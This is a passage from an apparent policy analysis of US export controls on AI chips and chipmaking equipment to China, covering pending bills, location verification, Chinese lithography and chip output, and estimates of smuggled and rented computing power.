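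The agency's record makes this hard to accept. When BIS wrote that requirement in October 2023, it asked the public how to deal with rented computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). It would have had less reason to ask if the rule already covered the main cases. Data-centre companies could reasonably have concluded that renting chips to Chinese customers was legal.

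A court may not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS make rules without the usual public consultation and removes most of the ordinary grounds for challenging them in court. An opponent would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, and a company that depends on BIS for licences might hesitate to sue.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could remove much of the doubt. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three export-control bills in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders had already approved them. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Support for the three export-control bills had grown in November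 after reports about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Only BIS's licensing policy now prevents these sales, and the administration can change that policy at any time. The House version, as introduced, would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). These provisions could give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The second bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

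The third, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of locating advanced chips after export. Companies could use inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check a chip's location using signals. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A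 smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light in the fibre, so a chip in China can't appear to be in Singapore.

The US Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia had confirmed months earlier that its software could show which country a chip was in. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software.

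Locating a chip doesn't stop anyone from using it, and the Chip Security Act provides no way to switch off a smuggled one. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify that it has a valid operating licence before going online.

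## Restricting chipmaking equipment, selling chips, and China's own production

A government can ban exports of AI chips, the machines that make them, or both. Banning chip exports gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, but banning machine exports limits how much those chipmakers can supply.

### Khan and Flynn's proposal

In 2020 Khan and Flynn proposed withholding chipmaking machines from China while letting it keep buying finished chips for peaceful commercial use. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would stop approving exports of lithography machines to China if the machines could print chips at 45 nm or below. They already required licences for most of these machines but usually granted them. They would also normally refuse licences for other tools that only they and a few partners made.

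If the democracies refused to sell China chips as well as chipmaking equipment, Chinese customers would have to buy from Chinese fabs, and the revenue would help those fabs improve. Khan and Flynn therefore warned that chip controls might be unwise until equipment controls had reduced China's chipmaking capacity. After that, the democracies could refuse chips to a weapons programme or a surveillance agency, and the buyer would have no good domestic alternative.

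They expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run. The world would need as many chips as before, so other countries would build the fabs that China couldn't and buy machines for them.

Khan and Flynn forecast that under this plan, Chinese companies' share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. If capacity is measured in transistors instead of wafers, to adjust for quality, their share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

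The forecast assumed that Chinese fabs would lose all their capacity at 45 nm and below as their imported machines wore out, because foreign engineers could no longer repair them. There was a precedent in 2018, when the memory maker Fujian Jinhua halted production after US restrictions led American and Dutch toolmakers to withdraw their staff. The forecast left out foreign-owned fabs in China. If those fabs could still import machines, the quality-adjusted share of all fabs in China would fall only from 6.1% to 3.3%.

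China's share hasn't collapsed. The closest recent figure comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. It estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's quality-adjusted capacity at 7 nm and below, which gives China 2.6% to 2.8% of the total. Unlike Khan and Flynn's measure, this one leaves out older nodes. But they had counted no Chinese company with existing or planned 7 nm capacity in 2019, so China has since gained capacity at the nodes they most wanted to deny it.

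This doesn't show that their plan would have failed, because no government tried it. The Netherlands withheld EUV machines, but China could still buy most of the other equipment. Khan and Flynn also predicted that a ban on EUV alone would keep Chinese fabs from getting past 7 nm for the foreseeable future, and that forecast has largely held.

### The allied controls and their gaps

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The next best machines use immersion lithography, which shines deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

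In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American equipment to China's advanced fabs. In January 2023 Japan, the Netherlands and the United States informally agreed to limit sales of other lithography tools, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Japan announced its controls that May, and the Netherlands followed in June. The Dutch rules at first covered only the best immersion machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended them to more immersion models and to inspection tools.

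The American rules cover many foreign-made tools as well as American exports, while Japan and the Netherlands mainly control their own exporters. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies sell China equipment and servicing that American companies can't, and that American companies also use loopholes, such as exporting from plants abroad.

The largest gap in the equipment controls is for older immersion machines. ASML can still sell most Chinese fabs its NXT:1980i, which is good enough for 7 nm processors and older kinds of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank. The bans on such machines apply only to listed Chinese companies, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition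 with China. An unlisted company can buy the machine for older chips and later use it for advanced ones. In 2026 the committee noted that Huali, an unlisted company, was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai.

Chinese fabs stockpiled chipmaking equipment before each new rule. Their share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, when China spent $38 billion with major foreign toolmakers. Brown estimates that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports a separate estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

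Machines already in China also need parts and repairs. An immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's engineers often do on site. The House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were also upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep making 7 nm chips. This weakens Khan and Flynn's assumption that the machines would wear out without their makers' support, although the fabs still had some of that support. American officials can't easily check how a fab uses its tools, because a visit requires Chinese permission and can take months to arrange.

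The Match Act, which congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill, would restrict sales of immersion machines to all of China and ban servicing at advanced fabs. Allies would have eight months to adopt similar rules before Washington acted alone. A servicing ban could backfire. A lithography veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that a Chinese lithography company would hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study them.

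### Making advanced chips without EUV

The finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure have a width of roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and can't go below 0.25. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nm and has an aperture of 1.35, so with a k of 0.265 its limit is 38 nm, the same figure as in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm and has an aperture of 0.33. Even with a less demanding k of 0.32, it can print lines of 13 nm.

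The finest metal lines in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses multi-patterning to print them with DUV light. In the simplest version, one mask prints every other line and a second mask prints the lines in between. Some layers need four exposures. Each exposure has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres and adds etching and inspection steps, so defects become more likely.

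A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need more than one exposure. If 12 layers each needed four exposures instead of one, the fab would make 36 extra passes, or about 45% more. Fedasiuk and Torres give a somewhat higher estimate of 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) reports that SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022 and reached volume production with an improved version in 2023, five years after TSMC. SMIC's best current process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20%. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their transistors any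 further with the tools they have.

Estimates of SMIC's yield vary widely. In 2025 IFP used reported yields of 5% to 20% for Huawei's AI chips, compared with probably 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. Industry insiders quoted in late 2026 put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV at about 40%, half the usual level. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. If a wafer costs 45% more and yields half as many good dies, each good die costs 2.9 times as much (1.45 ÷ 0.5).

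Huawei has adapted its designs to this problem by using smaller dies. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, and the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Under the yield formula introduced earlier, a 40% yield on a 400 mm² die implies 0.23 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 22% of the larger dies would work. The smaller dies have less room for arithmetic units, which is one reason the 950 is weak for a 2026 chip.

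Estimates of wafer output also vary. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Chan (2026) cites a Nikkei report that Chinese foundries want to increase advanced output from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within two years. (Chan gives these as yearly figures, but they are close to the other estimates only if they are monthly.) Outsiders find such numbers increasingly hard to check. According to American Affairs, China put the research company TechInsights on its unreliable entity list after the company reported on the origin of Huawei's chips.

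### How much computing power Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million far more powerful ones. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

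Advocates of export controls often say that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The figure comes from an October 2025 study by IFP, and Feith repeated it to the Senate in June 2026. IFP took its lower bound from SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, and its upper bound from Bloomberg, which expected it to rise. The table compares IFP's range with two later estimates, one of them from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

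| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP (October 2025) | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% | All US companies |
| CFR (December 2025) | 2 million chips, a deliberately high assumption | About 4% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Under 4%, at most 6% | Nvidia |

The last two shares would be lower if they also counted chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. If Nvidia makes two-thirds of American AI computing capacity, Huawei's output is about 2.5% of the US total, based on Epoch AI's estimate. IFP's figure is therefore probably a little low now, but not by enough to change the argument. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Cambricon planned to make 500,000 in 2026, and Bernstein estimated in 2025 that all Chinese designers other than Huawei together made about half as much as Huawei.

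Much of Huawei's earlier production used foreign parts. Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, and stockpiled memory from South Korea. In October 2025, IFP wrote that every Huawei AI chip researchers had publicly taken apart contained foreign dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up these stocks in 2026, so production in 2027 will be a better test of what China can make on its own.

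Huawei will probably make more chips each year and still fall further behind Nvidia. By CFR's figures, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes five times as many chips. Huawei plans to double performance with each Ascend generation through 2028. SMIC can't make transistors much denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, which are harder to make without defects.

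Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic circuits. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* that the Kirin 9050 phone chip already uses the method and that Huawei reports a 53.5% gain in transistor density. Huawei doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

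### Memory is the tighter limit for now

Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR around its shortage of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses a slower kind of memory that the Chinese company CXMT already makes in quantity, and the 950PR accounts for half of the 1.5 million Ascends. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled Korean HBM. Only about 240,000 use HBM from CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC, and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

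A rough calculation suggests that processor dies are less scarce than memory. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². At a 40% yield, 57 work, enough for 28 chips with two dies each. To make 1.07 million Ascend 950s, SMIC would need about 38,000 wafers a year, or some 3,000 a month. That is 5% of SemiAnalysis's estimate of its capacity for 2026. But if the yield were 5%, the lowest figure IFP used, SMIC would need 25,000 wafers a month, and processor dies could be as scarce as memory.

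Chan considers advanced fabrication the main bottleneck, and the House committee wrote in 2026 that SMIC had yet to make advanced processors in volume. Epoch AI considers memory more important, which fits better with Huawei's decision to put slow memory in half its chips. The two shortages also share a cause, since CXMT needs restricted equipment to make HBM, just as SMIC does to make processors.

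HBM is also the area where China could improve fastest. IFP found that China made almost no HBM in 2025 and forecast that it would make enough in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It thinks that by then the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more than the memory supply.

### Building lithography machines in China

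In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai began manufacturing immersion DUV machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. That is far fewer than the 90 a year China has been importing, and new machines usually take years to become reliable. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) reports no near-term threat to ASML.

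EUV is much further off. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype machine, but Tom's Hardware says it has not made any chips. No primary source has confirmed Chinese media reports that Huawei would begin mass production with EUV in 2026.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese. The source is only one part of an EUV machine, and it produces 15 watts, while ASML's sources produce 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as at 250, which is too slow for a commercial fab. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production.

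AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* starts from ASML's history. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to machines that chipmakers used in mass production. If China took as long from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that stage in 2038. China could be faster, because its engineers know that EUV works and it can hire people who have worked on it. But ASML had help from the best suppliers in several countries, which China can't openly use. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to affect chip production before 2030.

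Until then, China's capacity will depend heavily on how many DUV machines it can import, so the rules for these older machines matter a great deal. Brown calculated what China could produce if it solved all its other equipment problems and used every immersion machine for AI chips. With the machines it already has, it could make about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035. If imports continued at the rate of 2024 and 2025, it could come close to parity within ten years in the most favourable scenarios. These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts, and Brown supports a ban.

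### Does refusing chips help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics of the chip ban argue that it has given Chinese companies the customers that Khan and Flynn wanted to keep from them. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. In 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, and Huawei had about half of that, according to figures from the research company IDC that Chan cites. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2026 that US policy had "already largely backfired", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

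Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. SMIC was founded in 2000. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030, and the following year it repeated the goal of self-sufficiency in its Made in China 2025 plan. Huawei announced its first large Ascend chip in 2019, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best products. Feith adds that China built its solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without facing comparable controls.

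The controls didn't create China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they seem to have strengthened and redirected it. By 2017, China's main chip fund had put 65% of its early money into fabs and only 8% into equipment and materials. Chan argues that US actions against Huawei and EUV sales during Trump's first term, and the controls of 2022 and 2023, pushed Beijing to localise the whole supply chain. Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

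That increase is a problem for Khan and Flynn's argument as well as for the argument for the chip ban. Withholding machines gives Chinese toolmakers a captive market, just as withholding chips does for Chinese chip designers. The case for withholding machines therefore depends on their being much harder to replace than chips. The evidence supports this for lithography. *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) reports that a CSET study found little Chinese progress in the five years to 2025. The Shanghai DUV machines are a real but small advance since then. Chinese suppliers are improving faster in etching, deposition and cleaning, so controls on those tools may lose their effect sooner.

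China's government has given its chipmakers a protected market even when American law allowed competition. In 2025, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 and another weakened chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Washington allowed sales of the H200, but none had reached China by April 2026. Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had shipped only small batches by its second quarter, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on remarks by Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu.

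Supporters of the controls take this as proof that selling chips wouldn't keep China dependent. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, though it also said that US restrictions had sped up China's efforts since 2019. But the timing also supports the critics, because Chinese officials began pushing companies towards domestic chips after Washington abruptly banned the H20 in April 2025. Xu says that Huawei's chips are weaker than imported ones but that their supply is guaranteed. An offer to resume sales may not restore the trust that the ban destroyed, so its outcome can't show what would have happened if the United States had never restricted chips.

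In the short run, Nvidia's sales in China have little effect on Chinese chip production. Xu admits that Huawei can't meet demand even within China. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it would make the same number with or without competition from Nvidia. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* therefore argues that American chips would add to China's computing power and do little to slow Huawei.

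Over several years, customers matter more. A protected company can charge higher prices and spend the profits on research. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* reports that SMIC's net profit rose 123.4% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. It attributes the rise to the AI boom and says the controls accelerated China's efforts. SMIC also makes many ordinary chips, so its profit is weak evidence about AI. Software is a clearer case. DeepSeek has been adapting its own programs to Ascend chips and has released tools to help other developers do the same. Every Ascend buyer can benefit from this work, which DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do if it had plentiful Nvidia chips.

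Khan and Flynn's plan also relied on China's dependence to give the democracies leverage. Brown agrees that leverage varies with the source of the computing power. An American company can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. It loses control of an exported chip after delivery but can refuse to send more. It has almost no influence over a chip that China makes with its own tools. This is an argument for renting or selling chips, provided that China doesn't use the time to replace them with its own.

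Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that imported chips were meant to help China "catch up better" and might eventually help it take the lead, according to the House committee. Chip sales are therefore unlikely to persuade China to stop building its own chip industry. They could still give Chinese companies less reason to improve Ascend software, but only equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can make.

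Governments adopted nearly the reverse of Khan and Flynn's sequence. From 2022 the United States barred sales of the best chips to China, which increased demand for Chinese chips, while Chinese fabs could still import the DUV machines needed to make them.

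## Where China's computing power comes from and what further chip sales would add

Chinese companies get AI computing power by buying chips designed in China, importing foreign chips legally, obtaining smuggled ones, and renting chips in data centres abroad. In October 2026 IFP estimated the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s. Smuggled and rented chips supplied nearly half of it, so the total depends heavily on how well the United States enforces its rules.

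### An account by channel

Nobody publishes a complete count, so analysts estimate each channel separately. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It used sales estimates and company reports for Chinese chips and legal imports, and Monte Carlo simulations for smuggling and renting. These simulations repeatedly pick random values for each uncertain quantity and record the spread of results.

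That same month, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated only smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported IFP's October totals, and a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reported IFP's percentages. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* presented a newer model of rented computing power.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Source and date | Method |
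|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Reported shipments |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Sales estimates |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Simulation |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, through 2025 | Simulation from known cases and resale market |
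| Smuggling | about 1 million (22%) | – | IFP, October 2026 | Count by channel |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Simulation from known clusters |
| Remote access | about 1.1 million (24%) | – | IFP, October 2026 | Count by channel |
| Remote access | about 1.2 million (a fifth) | – | ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Model of large clusters |
| All channels | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Sum |
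| All channels | 4.6 million | – | IFP, October 2026 | Sum |

Huawei accounts for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with 44,000.

### Why the totals differ

Much of the difference between 2.8 million and 4.6 million H100-equivalents is probably growth. If ChinaTalk's figures describe the end of 2025, Chinese chips and legal imports together supplied 1.36 million by then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026. If other Chinese designers add half as many as Huawei, nine months of production would add about a million, bringing the total from Chinese chips and legal imports to 2.35 million. That is close to the 2.5 million implied by IFP's percentages, which attribute 54% of the 4.6 million to those two sources.

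The percentages also depend on what counts as China's computing power. Epoch AI says its median estimate for smuggled chips would be about a third of the Chinese total, while ChinaTalk's estimate puts the share at 16%. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is higher, and its total also seems to leave out rented chips. If ChinaTalk's total left them out too, its smuggled share would be 25%.

The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. By that measure, the about 1.5 million H20s China bought count as just 224,000 H100s. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so by memory speed the same chips would equal 1.8 million H100s. China's legal imports are therefore worth much more for answering users than their figure in the table. Huawei's chips may be worth less than theirs, since software problems keep them below their peak speed. ChinaTalk's totals for China do not subtract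 worn-out chips.

ChinaTalk also asked a second analyst to work backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models. Working independently, that analyst also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods have wide margins of error.

Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* gives an official figure for China's AI computing capacity of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That equals 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. The report doesn't give the number format, so the figure is only a rough check on the order of magnitude.

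### Licences and deliveries

According to licence data released in November 2026, exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26%. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so if all the approved chips were H200s, they would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of IFP's total for China.

Very few of these chips have arrived. Besides an export licence, a sale requires the Chinese government's permission to import, a firm order from the customer, and tests by an American laboratory on samples from each shipment. In early March 2026 Nvidia stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing's approval, then restarted later that month. Its shipments stayed small, and in November it told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed products to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027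 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Counting all the approved chips as part of China's supply would therefore overstate it considerably.

The 3.4 million requested is also an imperfect measure of demand. Buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, and others who expect a refusal may not apply.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without a decision. According to ChinaTalk, approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

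### How much smuggling

Publicly alleged cases of chip smuggling to China add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI adjusted this total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales gave a separate estimate of 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000.

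The calculation depends most on what share of smuggling investigators and journalists discover. Epoch AI assumed they discover about a quarter, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. If 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are known, the total would be 2 million at a 10% detection rate and 250,000 at 80%.

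Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that diverted most of them to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth arrived there. The case is still in court. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 because of the news.

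The second case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company on the Entity List. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They might have been in storage, in transit or at another site, so Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

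Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025) published a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 216,000 chips for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year was 280,000, which is 30% higher. In H100-equivalents the difference was 54%, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were powerful Blackwells.

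Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though it may include some of the servers in that case. Legal trade can also cause such gaps, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent.

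Public purchasing records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The finding is more useful as evidence of who gets the chips than of how many there are.

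Enforcement has been thin. The Commerce Department had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, and only one covered Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the department should have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026, including some at new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and 65 a year later if Congress funds them. An officer's visit to a warehouse in December 2025 helped build one of the largest smuggling prosecutions. More officers will probably find more cases, so a rise in known smuggling in 2027 wouldn't necessarily mean that smuggling had increased.

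### What location verification could show

Regular location checks would replace some of this guesswork. The signal-timing method that Congress is considering could confirm that a chip was within 500 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but no part of China. Timing the chip's replies to servers in several cities would narrow the area.

In the Megaspeed case, such checks could have shown whether the 50,000 uncounted chips were still in Southeast Asia. Analysts could also use them to measure what share of the chips exported to a whole region had stopped responding, which would be a much better basis for an estimate than a detection rate for tax evasion.

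A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, but it could also be broken, in a warehouse or cut off from the internet for security reasons, so someone still has to inspect the site. Software checks also miss chips whose owners never install the software, which probably includes most of the chips already in China.

Location verification helps detect smuggling, but even a perfect check wouldn't show who was using a chip. If ByteDance rented a chip in Johor, the check would show only that the chip was in Johor. To measure remote access, the government needs records of data centres' customers. It would also need to know who those customers serve, since a local company can rent the chips and pass the computing power on.

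### Rented computing power

ChinaTalk called its April estimate of remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". It had chip counts for a few overseas clusters, used ranges for the other known ones, and added an allowance for any that hadn't been found. American cloud companies declined to say how much computing power they rented to Chinese customers.

Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk. The tenants are probably Chinese, but the data-centre companies don't always name them.

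Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies for training their most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them.

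Chinese companies may also rent a lot of computing power inside the United States. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60%. This is a possibility rather than a measurement, but misjudging how much they rent could change the estimate of China's total by more than all the legally imported chips do.

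### IFP's model of H200 sales

In December 2025 IFP modelled how H200 sales would affect the American lead in computing power, comparing what each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China in 8-bit arithmetic and 49 times as much in 4-bit arithmetic.

The number format matters because Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while the H200 gains nothing. IFP assumed that about 70% of American computing power could benefit. The American total therefore rises by a factor of

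0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4,

and 21 × 2.4 is about 50, close to IFP's figure.

Unlimited H200 sales would shrink the lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times in 4-bit arithmetic, depending on how much Chinese companies spend. IFP assumed they would have the same budget as for Blackwell chips, plus up to $15 billion in state subsidies. An H200 cluster provides about 70% as much 8-bit training power per dollar as a B300 cluster.

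Two months earlier, IFP had modelled sales of the B30A, a proposed chip with half the B300's performance at half its price. These sales would have cut the American lead from 31-fold to less than fourfold. In the most extreme scenario, which also included comparable chips from Nvidia's American competitors, China would have gained 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States. The H200's effect is smaller mainly because it is a less attractive purchase.

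The Institute for Progress (IFP) draws its most striking numbers from scenarios with no limit on sales, but the January 2026 rule caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the cap would allow about 817,000 to one million chips. The number BIS approved falls within that range.

### When an H200 takes the place of a better chip

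The same paper asks whether H200s made for China would leave American customers with fewer chips. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's more powerful B200 needs eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers can't produce any more, each H200 uses the memory for

6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200.

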